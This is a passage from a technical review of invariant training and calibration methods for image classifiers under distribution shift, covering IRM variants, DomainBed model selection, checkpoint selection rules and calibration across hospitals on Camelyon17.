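The clearest difference from ERM is on VLCS, where IRMv1 is worse calibrated, with an ECE of 22.79 ± 0.85 against 12.55 ± 1.39. IB-IRM has a lower ECE than ERM on all three datasets, but the difference on PACS is well within the noise. On Rotated MNIST, IB-IRM halves ERM's ECE, but its probabilities are less useful overall, with lower accuracy (85.4% against 88.3%) and higher log loss (0.48 against 0.41).

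Early stopping made accuracy only roughly equal across methods. On PACS, accuracy ranged from 67.2% for Bayesian IRM to 76.9% for IRMv1, so Bayesian IRM's high calibration error there may come partly from its lower accuracy.

Yoshida and Naganuma give two explanations for the results of IB-IRM. The bottleneck may remove unstable features, or it may just prevent overconfidence. Their experiments cannot separate the two because they never tested the bottleneck without the IRMv1 penalty, whose smallest weight was 1. ERM with the same bottleneck, or with temperature scaling, would be a useful control.

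### From equal ECE to invariance

Yoshida and Naganuma treat the variance of ECE across environments as a measure of invariance. A model is invariant if cases with the same output have the same accuracy in every environment. When the outputs of such a model are grouped into bins, each bin has the same accuracy and about the same mean confidence in every environment, so the gap between the two is also about the same. If the model is overconfident in every bin, ECE adds up these gaps, so it should be equal across environments.

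This argument only works if each bin also holds the same share of cases in every environment. Suppose that in every environment, a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, and 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The model is invariant, but its ECE is 4 points in an environment where 20% of cases receive the higher confidence and 16 points in one where 80% do. The variance of these values is 36, more than the average of any method in the first table.

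Equal ECE also does not imply invariance, because different errors can have the same average. The ERM solution to the two-bit problem relies on colour and errs in opposite directions in the two training environments, yet its ECE is 4.3 points in both. The variance of ECE across them is therefore zero, and the problem appears only in the test environment. A developer without labels from that environment could not use the measure to detect it.

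Equal ECE does not imply good calibration either. *Expectation Consistency Loss* gives an example with one input, centred on −0.5 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The predicted and true probabilities depend only on the input's distance from zero. When the model predicts 75%, the true rate is 50% in both environments, so the model is invariant but miscalibrated. The paper also proves that, under covariate shift, the outcome rate at a given score is equal in two environments exactly when the cases with that score have the same average true probability in both. This condition applies to each score separately, so it cannot be checked with an average over all scores.

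Yoshida and Naganuma accept that a uniformly overconfident model would be invariant, but they found that when their trained networks had similar ECE in training and test, both values were usually small. They conclude that invariance and calibration in every environment coincide in practice. This reply is strongest for networks whose ECE is close to zero everywhere, since a model that is nearly calibrated in every environment is also nearly invariant. In such cases the small ECE justifies the conclusion, and the similarity between training and test adds little. The reply is weaker on PACS and VLCS, where even IB-IRM has a test ECE of 12 and 8 points respectively.

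The variance also depends mainly on the test error when the training errors are small. If k training environments all have an ECE of a and the test environment has an ECE of b, the variance is

$$\frac{k}{(k+1)^2}\,(b-a)^2 .$$

With three training environments and a = 3 points on VLCS, this gives 17 for ERM, 5 for IB-IRM and 73 for IRMv1, compared with reported values of 18, 6 and 66. The variance and the test ECE rank all six methods in the same order on Rotated MNIST and VLCS, so the variance adds little evidence of invariance beyond the test ECE.

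A plot of the features a small network learned on Rotated MNIST gives more direct evidence. With IB-IRM, the classes formed similar clusters for training and test images, while with IRMv1 the clusters changed between the two. But the plot covers only one dataset, and compressing the features to two dimensions can distort distances.

### Why the IRMv1 penalty can become small

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain why IRMv1 may do little in a large network. Its penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier w. If the total training loss is at most δ, and the slope changes by at most L when w changes by 1, then in every training environment

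$$\lvert \nabla_w R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\rvert^2 \le 2L\delta .$$

The bound holds because a loss can't be negative. If the slope is g, changing w by g/L in the downhill direction lowers the loss by at least g²/(2L), so a slope steeper than the bound would take the loss below zero.

Suppose a network gives 99.9% to the correct class of every training image in a two-class problem. Each image contributes 0.001 × 6.9 to the slope, and the penalty is about 0.00005, whether the network recognised the object, relied on the background or memorised the image. Yoshida and Slavakis used ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million parameters, while PACS and VLCS have roughly 10,000 images each. A network that memorises its training images has a small penalty because it makes hardly any training errors, whereas the penalty in the colour-based solution that Kamath and colleagues found was zero because errors cancelled.

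Yoshida and Slavakis propose to square the slope for each case before averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi) = E_e\Big[\,\big\lvert \nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X),Y)\big\rvert^2\Big].$$

This quantity is never smaller than the original penalty. It is also linear in the distribution of the data, so a weighted sum of its values is the penalty for a weighted mixture of the environments. The weights may be negative, like those that produce the Colored MNIST test environment from the two training environments. The "maximum" version of the penalty uses the worst mixture whose weights add up to 1 and are all at least α_min, and the "variance" version penalises differences between environments:

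$$C_{\max} = (1-m\,\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e, \qquad C_{\mathrm{var}} = \sum_e J_e + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\{J_e\}).$$

The lowest α_min tested in the image experiments was −1, which allows weights of 2 and −1 when there are two environments. On Colored MNIST, these weights can produce an imaginary environment where colour agrees with the label in 2 × 80% − 90% = 70% of cases, compared with 10% in the real test environment.

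The new penalty does not fully solve the problem, since the network with 99.9% confidence still has a J_e of only 0.00005. It also penalises correct probabilities. With log loss, a calibrated prediction of p contributes p(1 − p)(logit p)² on average. This contribution is 0.23 for the shape-only model that predicts 75%, while the original penalty is zero. A constant prediction of 50% has a J_e of zero, so the new penalty can favour uninformative predictions over correct ones.

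The first test of the penalties used simulated linear regressions with five causes and five effects of the outcome. As the two training environments became more alike, the mean squared error in the weights of the causes rose from 0.49 to 1.42 with IRMv1, and from 0.22 to 1.01 with the maximum version. A model that gives the causes no weight would have an error of 1, so no method did better than that when the environments were most alike.

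The image experiments included Colored MNIST, Colored FashionMNIST (the same design with pictures of clothing), PACS and VLCS. The test environment for PACS was again paintings, but for VLCS it was SUN09 instead of VOC2007. Yoshida and Slavakis also added their penalties to Bayesian IRM and to BLOC-IRM, which solves the two-level IRM problem more directly. Each cell in the table gives test ECE followed by adaptive calibration error, both in percentage points and averaged over three seeds.

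| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9 / 57.8 | 54.4 / 54.5 | 12.8 / 12.3 | 22.1 / 22.0 | 36.8 / 36.6 |
| IRMv1 | 10.4 / 14.0 | 17.8 / 20.2 | 14.7 / 14.1 | 22.8 / 22.6 | 16.4 / 17.7 |
| IRMv1, variance | 10.5 / 14.0 | 17.9 / 20.2 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 23.0 / 22.6 | 16.1 / 17.3 |
| IRMv1, maximum | 10.5 / 13.8 | 13.8 / 17.7 | 16.6 / 16.1 | 19.8 / 19.9 | 15.2 / 16.9 |
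| Bayesian IRM | 10.1 / 13.8 | 19.6 / 21.0 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 22.8 / 22.9 | 16.3 / 17.5 |
| Bayesian IRM, variance | 10.0 / 13.3 | 19.4 / 20.7 | 13.5 / 13.2 | 23.5 / 23.1 | 16.6 / 17.6 |
| Bayesian IRM, maximum | 9.5 / 13.0 | 13.4 / 16.7 | 13.4† / 12.4† | 22.9 / 23.0 | 15.3 / 16.8 |
| BLOC-IRM | 13.7 / 16.5 | 10.4 / 14.9 | 18.4 / 17.9 | 17.8 / 19.1 | 15.1 / 17.1 |
| BLOC-IRM, variance | 11.6† / 14.6† | 11.6† / 14.6† | 18.6 / 18.0 | 15.6 / 16.7 | 14.7 / 16.5 |
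| BLOC-IRM, maximum | 13.0 / 15.6 | 13.7 / 17.2 | 19.0 / 18.4 | 14.1 / 15.6 | 14.9 / 16.7 |

The cells marked † probably contain copying errors. Some of their values duplicate those in a neighbouring cell, including the spread over seeds, and do not fit the printed averages.

Every IRM method has less than half of ERM's average error, but the coloured datasets account for the whole difference. On PACS, no method beats ERM on ECE or accuracy, and the maximum version of IRMv1 has a higher ECE and is 4 points less accurate. On VLCS, plain IRMv1 is slightly worse than ERM, but the maximum version is better than ERM, with an ECE of 19.8 against 22.1 and an accuracy of 59.0% against 57.7%. All forms of BLOC-IRM also have a lower ECE than ERM on VLCS, but they are about 4 to 6 points less accurate.

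The extrapolated penalties change the results much less than switching from ERM to IRMv1 does. On Colored MNIST, the variance version raises IRMv1's accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% but leaves its ECE at about 10.5. The variance version slightly increases the average ECE of Bayesian IRM, although Yoshida and Slavakis describe the improvement in calibration as consistent.

IRMv1's ECE on VLCS exceeded ERM's by 10 points in the 2024 study and by less than 1 point in this one. The two studies used different test collections, penalty weights and training lengths. Yoshida and Slavakis set the weight to 1 on PACS and VLCS, which leaves IRMv1 close to ERM when the penalty itself is small.

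### Other benchmarks and larger networks

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* compares VREx with ERM on two other datasets, using ordinary ECE. On OfficeHome, ERM had a lower ECE than VREx (11.7 points against 13.7) and a higher accuracy (65.8% against 57.6%). On TerraIncognita, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations, VREx had a lower ECE than ERM (26.2 points against 32.3) and a lower log loss (2.25 against 2.49), but was less accurate (40.5% against 46.2%).

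Two further studies varied the strength of other invariance penalties and measured only accuracy. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), increasing the penalty on PACS kept making the features of different styles more alike, but test accuracy peaked at a penalty weight of 0.01 and collapsed when the penalty became too strong. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) found no benefit from a stronger penalty on VLCS, whichever of the four collections was the test environment.

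The choice of network may matter more than the choice of penalty. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, fine-tuned 100 pre-trained networks with 3 million to 600 million parameters. On the PACS paintings, ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Replacing ERM with the best alternative algorithm raised the PACS accuracy of ResNet-50, a medium-sized network, from 88.1% to 89.1%, while a larger network trained with ERM reached 96.7%. The corresponding figures for VLCS were 76.4%, 77.5% and 82.2%. Yoshida and Slavakis tested only ResNet-18 on these photographs, so their results don't show whether an IRM penalty would improve the probabilities of a much larger network.

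## Choosing which version of a model to keep

Training produces many candidate models because developers try several learning rates and penalty weights, repeat runs with different random starting weights, and save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every few hundred steps. They then have to choose one without labels from the new hospital. A comparison of ERM with an invariant method therefore also compares the rules used to choose the two models. On Colored MNIST, for example, Yoshida and Naganuma chose networks by test accuracy, which a hospital could not do without labels.

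### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a training method without a selection rule is incomplete. They built DomainBed, a testbed that runs nine methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Each environment of a dataset serves in turn as the test environment, and the others are the source domains. For every method and test environment, DomainBed trains networks with 20 random combinations of settings and applies three rules:

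- Source validation keeps the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra networks that each omit one source domain, and measures accuracy on the omitted domain. It keeps the settings with the best average and retrains on all source domains.
- Oracle selection uses labelled images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it for reference and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

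They repeated the whole procedure three times, which required training 45,900 networks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for six of the nine methods.

| Method | All datasets, source validation | All datasets, leave-one-out | All datasets, oracle | Colored MNIST, source validation | Colored MNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
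| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |

No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point under any selection rule. ERM also did better than the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that competing methods might gain from the same changes.

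On Colored MNIST, IRM is 12 points ahead of ERM under oracle selection, but under source validation both score about 52%. That score is an average over three test environments. For two of them, the training data includes the environment with misleading colours, so colour agrees with the label in about half of the pooled images, and ERM relies on shape and is right about 75% of the time. When the environment with misleading colours is the test, ERM is right about 10% of the time, which brings its average to about 53%. Colored MNIST accounts for IRM's small lead in the overall oracle average. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

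Oracle selection inflates results more when there is only one test environment, because a network is more likely to do well by chance on one environment than on several. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) finds that the difference in test accuracy between oracle selection and selection on in-distribution data shrinks as the number of test environments grows.

### Where the finding stands now

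The finding has largely held up for accuracy, although some newer methods beat ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* lists accuracies under source validation, averaged over PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. With ResNet-50, ERM reaches 59.8%, CORAL 58.1% and IRM 52.2%. The best method there, at 61.9%, is SAGM, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. ERM also reaches 61.9% with a different network, DeiT-S/16. Such results vary widely between papers. For example, IRM averages 58.7% on the same four datasets in the DomainBed results of 2020.

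Large published gains have sometimes shrunk in reruns. Information-bottleneck ERM, which adds a bottleneck to ERM without the IRM penalty, had a published accuracy of 56.4% on TerraIncognita, compared with 46.1% for ERM. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods, information-bottleneck ERM scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%, and on OfficeHome information-bottleneck ERM was 1.5 points worse than ERM.

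A weak baseline can produce a similar effect. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2 to 4 points on three datasets, but its ERM baseline reaches only 62.2% accuracy on PACS, compared with 85.7% in DomainBed. When the whole network is fine-tuned and photographs are the test environment, the new method scores 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four PACS styles, so this test leaves little room for differences.

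The most extensive recent comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks and conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. This fits their sentiment analysis results, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. However, the method that did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM, so a developer could not have relied on its success with kitchen activities when choosing a method for motor faults.

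All these comparisons measure accuracy. A method that ties with ERM on accuracy could still give better or worse probabilities.

### Calibration across the source domains

Calibration on the source domains might reveal networks that rely on colour, even if accuracy there favours them. In the two-bit problem, the ERM solution is miscalibrated in each training environment, while the shape-only solution is calibrated in both. Wald and colleagues therefore propose choosing the model with the lowest average ECE across the source domains from those that meet a minimum accuracy there. They recalibrate each candidate first, because a model that uses only stable features can still be overconfident everywhere, which a simple adjustment would fix.

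They tested the idea on their 300 Colored MNIST networks. Average ECE on held-out source images had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, so better-calibrated networks were nearly always more accurate on the test data. The IRMv1 penalty, measured on the same images, had a correlation of −0.59 with test accuracy.

ECE's practical advantage is smaller than the difference in correlation suggests. Wald and colleagues used ECE and the IRMv1 penalty separately to select a network. In the original problem, the results were similar except at high accuracy thresholds, where the IRMv1 penalty ranked the ERM networks badly. ECE selected a better network in the variant with 95% reliable shapes, where the IRMv1 penalty is zero for a colour-based solution.

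The accuracy threshold matters more than either quantity. The network with the best source accuracy was right in only 11% of test cases. Selecting by ECE with a threshold just below 75% gave a network that was right in 65.0% of test cases, but test accuracy fell sharply when the threshold was above 75%. The shape-only solution has a source accuracy of exactly 75%, which Wald and colleagues knew from how the problem was constructed. A developer with hospital data would have to guess how much accuracy a stable model loses.

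The correlation is also much weaker under other kinds of shift. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained small networks on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted or perturbed versions. They scored each selection rule by its regret, which is 0 if the rule always picks the network whose accuracy drops least from training to test and 1 if it always picks the one whose accuracy drops most. Selecting by ECE on the training images gave a regret of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for validation accuracy and 0.39 for a random choice. The intervals for ECE and validation accuracy overlap widely. Low regret does not guarantee good test accuracy, because a network that was inaccurate to begin with can also have a small drop.

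### Reliability among nearly equal checkpoints

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* applies a similar rule to checkpoints of the same training run. The study covers ERM, IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and CORAL on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Four test environments per dataset, three sets of settings and three random repetitions give a total of 540 runs, each with 51 checkpoints.

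The rule keeps every checkpoint whose source-validation accuracy A is within half a percentage point of the run's best. Among these it selects

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta:\,A(\theta)\,\ge\,A_{\max}-0.5}\ \max\big\{\widetilde{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta),\ \widetilde{\mathrm{CwECE}}(\theta)\big\}.$$

The two quantities are log loss and class-wise ECE on the source domains, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the remaining checkpoints. Suppose three checkpoints remain, with log losses of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.72 and class-wise ECEs of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.0. The rescaled pairs are (1, 1), (0, 0.8) and (0.2, 0). The rule selects the third checkpoint because the larger value in its pair, 0.2, is lower than the larger value in either of the other pairs.

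The researchers developed the rule on PACS, so the other two datasets, with 360 runs, are the better test. The table compares the model versions selected using the rule with those selected using ordinary source validation. ECE here is the soft-bin version with squared gaps, multiplied by 100.

| Measure in the test environment | Mean change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.50 |
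| ECE | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Class-wise ECE | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Log loss | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

The improvement in calibration is small. ECE falls by about 10% on OfficeHome, from 2.77 to 2.48, and by about 2% on TerraIncognita, from 9.10 to 8.90. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat runs that share random seeds as independent. The researchers chose to take the larger of the two rescaled values only after seeing these datasets, though the alternatives they tried gave nearly the same results.

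The rule lowered test accuracy in 118 of the 540 runs, by at least one point in 76 of them. In the worst 5% of runs, accuracy fell by 3 points or more. For ERM on PACS, average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, while ECE and log loss both rose. ECE and log loss also rose for IRM and CORAL on TerraIncognita.

These mixed results are consistent with the weak relation between source and test rankings. Among the checkpoints that passed the accuracy filter, the rank correlation between source and test reliability was 0.51 on OfficeHome but only about 0.1 on the other two datasets. Source accuracy predicted test accuracy even less well among these checkpoints, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.14. Choosing a checkpoint with half a point less source accuracy therefore reduces test accuracy little on average.

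The same half-point tolerance would be far too strict on Colored MNIST. The shape-only solution is 10 points less accurate than ERM on the source domains, so the filter would remove it before any comparison of reliability.

Simpler methods do as well as the selection rule or better. Temperature scaling fitted on source data lowered the average ECE across the two datasets and five methods from 5.58 to 5.00, while the selection rule alone lowered it to 5.48. After temperature scaling, the models chosen by the two selection rules had nearly identical ECEs (5.00 and 4.99). In a separate set of OfficeHome runs, averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave an accuracy of 62.6% and an ECE of 1.95, compared with 61.0% and 2.36 for the selection rule. Averaging worked only after the network's internal normalisation statistics were recomputed on source images.

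### When calibration alone decides

Without the accuracy filter, selection by source ECE picked the untrained network in 94.4% of OfficeHome runs. With 65 classes, an untrained network gives each class a probability of around 1.5% and is correct around 1.5% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. The table compares four selection rules by their average results in the test environments.

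| Dataset | Selection rule | Accuracy | Soft-bin ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Best source accuracy | 60.9% | 2.77 | 4.27 |
| OfficeHome | Reliability within 0.5 points | 61.1% | 2.48 | 4.24 |
| OfficeHome | Lowest source ECE | 2.6% | 0.04 | 4.19 |
| OfficeHome | Lowest source log loss | 60.4% | 1.92 | 1.73 |
| PACS | Best source accuracy | 80.7% | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| PACS | Reliability within 0.5 points | 80.6% | 1.59 | 0.77 |
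| PACS | Lowest source ECE | 73.6% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| PACS | Lowest source log loss | 80.0% | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| TerraIncognita | Best source accuracy | 42.7% | 9.10 | 2.34 |
| TerraIncognita | Reliability within 0.5 points | 43.0% | 8.90 | 2.32 |
| TerraIncognita | Lowest source ECE | 41.4% | 6.86 | 2.08 |
| TerraIncognita | Lowest source log loss | 42.8% | 8.90 | 2.26 |

On the other two datasets, selecting by ECE kept the untrained network in fewer than 8% of runs, but it still lowered accuracy, by 7 points on PACS. Selecting by log loss avoids the collapse because log loss penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. Assigning equal probability to each of 65 classes gives a log loss of 4.17, and a trained network normally has a much lower loss on its source domains.

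Selecting by source log loss alone gives a lower test log loss and an equal or lower ECE than the accuracy-constrained rule on all three datasets, but its accuracy is 0.2 to 0.7 points lower. Its advantage is largest on OfficeHome, where the first two rules have a higher average log loss than an untrained network. A few IRM runs with extremely confident errors probably caused these high averages, since the average was only 2.12 when the researchers repeated the OfficeHome runs. Average log loss can therefore reflect a few failed runs more than the typical quality of a method's probabilities.

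### Validating on a held-out source domain

The source-based checkpoint rules described so far all test a network on new images from domains it was trained on. Leave-one-domain-out validation tests how training affects performance on a domain the network hasn't seen, which is closer to the actual task. The same study tried it for ERM and VREx. To choose a checkpoint for one test environment, the researchers trained extra networks on two of the three source domains and measured accuracy on the third. They then kept the checkpoint from the full run at the training step where average accuracy was highest. The ECE in this table is the ordinary hard-bin version, in percentage points.

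| Dataset | Method | Selection rule | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | ERM | Source accuracy | 65.8% | 11.7 | 1.501 |
| OfficeHome | ERM | Held-out domain | 65.8% | 9.3 | 1.447 |
| OfficeHome | VREx | Source accuracy | 57.6% | 13.7 | 1.935 |
| OfficeHome | VREx | Held-out domain | 57.2% | 12.4 | 1.924 |
| TerraIncognita | ERM | Source accuracy | 46.2% | 32.3 | 2.487 |
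| TerraIncognita | ERM | Held-out domain | 46.2% | 28.6 | 2.200 |
| TerraIncognita | VREx | Source accuracy | 40.5% | 26.2 | 2.249 |
| TerraIncognita | VREx | Held-out domain | 39.9% | 22.4 | 2.079 |

Under source-accuracy selection, ERM's ECE is 2.1 points lower than VREx's on OfficeHome and 6.1 points higher on TerraIncognita. Changing the selection rule lowers ECE by 1.3 to 3.8 points, with an average of 2.8, and almost no loss of accuracy. The choice of rule therefore affects ECE about as much as the choice of objective does on OfficeHome, and about half as much on TerraIncognita. It does not change which objective has the lower ECE on either dataset. On TerraIncognita, VREx's apparent advantage would have been 9.9 points if only VREx had used the held-out domain, and 2.4 points if only ERM had used it.

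The benefit of validating on a held-out domain seems to grow when the rule also chooses between the three sets of training settings. ECE was then 6.0 points lower than under the accuracy-constrained rule (interval 4.3 to 7.6), compared with 2.8 points lower when the settings were fixed. The 6.0-point figure comes from only three repetitions. With fixed settings, adding the reliability rule to held-out-domain validation lowered ECE by a further 0.6 points (interval 0.1 to 1.2).

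These gains require extra training, which took 216 additional runs in this study. DomainBed's results also show that leaving out a domain can lead to a poor choice of model. On Colored MNIST, the rule reduced ERM's accuracy from 52.0% to 34.2%, although it reduced accuracy by less than one point on average across the other six datasets.

The VREx results also depend on how thoroughly the researchers tuned it. They used the default settings and two random draws, with penalty weights from a range of 0.1 to 100,000, and the table averages the results of all three. Some of VREx's 6 to 8 point deficit in accuracy may come from unsuitable penalty weights. A search over 20 settings, like DomainBed's, would be more likely to avoid these.

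## Tumour slides from an unseen hospital

Most of the image benchmarks described so far use digits, drawings or everyday photographs. Camelyon17 is closer to the clinical problem, because its environments are real hospitals and its task is to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Researchers have used it to test both invariant training and methods that calibrate a model on several hospitals at once.

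### The Camelyon17 benchmark

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its version of Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 image patches of 96 by 96 pixels, cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue. The slides come from five hospitals in the Netherlands, ten from each. A model estimates the probability that the central region of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth supplies the validation data. The fifth is the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its patches look the most different.

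Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and the colours depend on the local procedure. Earlier research on similar slides found that staining was the main source of variation between hospitals. Differences in scanners and patient populations can add to it. The test patches are not unusually hard in themselves. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training data, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

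Half of the patches from every hospital contain tumour, so the base rate does not shift between hospitals. This balance is artificial, because most patches on a full slide are normal. If 2% of a slide's patches contained tumour, a correct prediction of 90% on the benchmark would correspond to a risk of only 16% on the full slide.

Koh and colleagues trained ten networks with each of four methods. The table shows each method's average accuracy in per cent and, for the test hospital, the standard deviation over the ten runs.

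| Method | Training hospitals, new patches | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |

ERM has the lowest accuracy at the validation hospital but the highest at the test hospital, where it leads CORAL by more than three standard errors and IRM by just under two. The hyperparameter search selected the smallest available penalty weight for both IRM and CORAL, so stronger penalties did not help even at the validation hospital.

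Variation between runs complicates any comparison on this dataset. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged in accuracy from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the test hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten runs did not remove this variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. The dataset also has just one test hospital, whose 85,054 patches overlap and come from ten slides, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent patients would.

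### Three ways to calibrate on several hospitals

Wald and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model on each training hospital improves its performance at an unseen hospital. With four training hospitals, their guarantee for linear classifiers would cover only one unstable feature, so the test goes well beyond their theory.

The simplest of their three methods is pooled isotonic regression. It replaces each score f with z(f), where z is the non-decreasing function that minimises the Brier score on validation data from all training hospitals together. Since this can leave every single hospital miscalibrated, robust isotonic regression instead minimises the Brier score of the worst environment:

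$$z^* = \arg\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\big(z(f_{e,i})-y_{e,i}\big)^2 .$$

Here N_e is the number of validation cases in environment e. In the earlier example of technicians' marks, a prediction of 90% corresponds to true rates of 85% and 95% at two hospitals with equal numbers of patients. Pooled regression keeps the 90%. If this were the only group, robust regression would choose 85%, which is right at the first hospital and 10 points too low at the second. It would do so because the Brier score includes both calibration error and the unavoidable uncertainty q(1 − q), which is larger for a rate q of 85% than for 95%. Minimising the worst Brier score therefore favours the hospital whose outcomes are hardest to predict, and can leave a larger calibration error elsewhere.

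Both regressions are applied after training and can only map the model's scores to new values. The third method, CLOvE, adds a penalty to the training loss for miscalibration in each environment, so training can also change which features the network uses.

CLOvE is trained using the gradient of its calibration penalty, so it needs a measure of calibration error without hard bins. Let r be the model's confidence in its predicted class, and let c be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. The confidence is calibrated if c − r averages zero at every value of r. Equivalently, E[(c − r)h(r)] = 0 for every well-behaved function h, since h could single out any narrow range of confidences.

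A kernel k(r, r′), which measures the similarity of two confidences, makes it possible to check all these functions at once. It assigns each confidence a feature vector φ(r) such that the inner product of φ(r) and φ(r′) is k(r, r′). Functions in the kernel's family have the form h(r) = ⟨h, φ(r)⟩, so

$$E\big[(c-r)\,h(r)\big] = \big\langle h,\ E[(c-r)\,\varphi(r)]\big\rangle .$$

Among functions of length at most 1, the largest value is the length of the vector on the right. This length is the kernel calibration error, also called maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). Writing out its square gives

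$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2 = E\big[(c-r)(c'-r')\,k(r,r')\big],$$

where (c, r) and (c′, r′) belong to two independently drawn cases. CLOvE estimates this quantity from the m_e cases of each environment and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{CLOvE} = \sum_e \frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j).$$

The IRMv1 penalty checks only one such function, h(r) = logit r. With a rich enough kernel and unlimited data, CLOvE is zero only if the confidence is calibrated in every environment.

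A model that always predicts the base rate also has zero penalty if all environments share that rate. On Camelyon17 this model would predict 50% for every patch, so training needs the ordinary loss as well as the penalty.

In practice the penalty is also less strict than the theory suggests. Wald and colleagues used the kernel exp(−2.5(r − r′)²), which gives confidences of 60% and 90% a similarity of 0.8. If half of the cases have 60% confidence, half have 90%, and both groups are overconfident by 10 points, MMCE² is 0.0090. If the first group is instead underconfident by 10 points, MMCE² falls to 0.0010, although the ECE is still 10 points. Chance adds an error of similar size. With 64 cases, the MMCE² estimate for a perfectly calibrated model with 75% confidence in every case averages 0.0029.

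### Accuracy after calibrating on four hospitals

Wald and colleagues used the same test hospital as Koh and colleagues but divided the rest of Camelyon17 differently. They trained on the other four hospitals and kept 15,000 patches from each to fit the calibration methods. For CLOvE, they attached a small network to the last hidden layer of the trained model and fitted that network on these 60,000 patches. The table gives the accuracy they reported at the test hospital in per cent, with standard deviations over four runs.

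| Original training | No calibration | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.7 ± 14.4 | 71.2 ± 8.9 | 71.2 ± 8.6 | 75.8 ± 4.9 |
| IRM | 70.9 ± 6.8 | 73.3 ± 6.6 | 73.4 ± 6.9 | 74.0 ± 6.1 |
| CORAL | 72.4 ± 4.4 | 76.0 ± 5.4 | 76.8 ± 6.5 | 80.0 ± 3.9 |

CLOvE raises average accuracy for all three training methods. The gain for ERM is 9.1 points, but with four runs, the standard error of the original ERM average alone is 7.2 points. The comparison may be more precise than this suggests because each fine-tuned model starts from a trained one, although the published averages do not show how much individual models improved.

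Pooled isotonic regression, which ignores the differences between hospitals, already produces about half of ERM's gain. It can't improve the order of the patches, so it raises accuracy by changing which scores lie above 50%. Robust regression adds less than one point to this gain.

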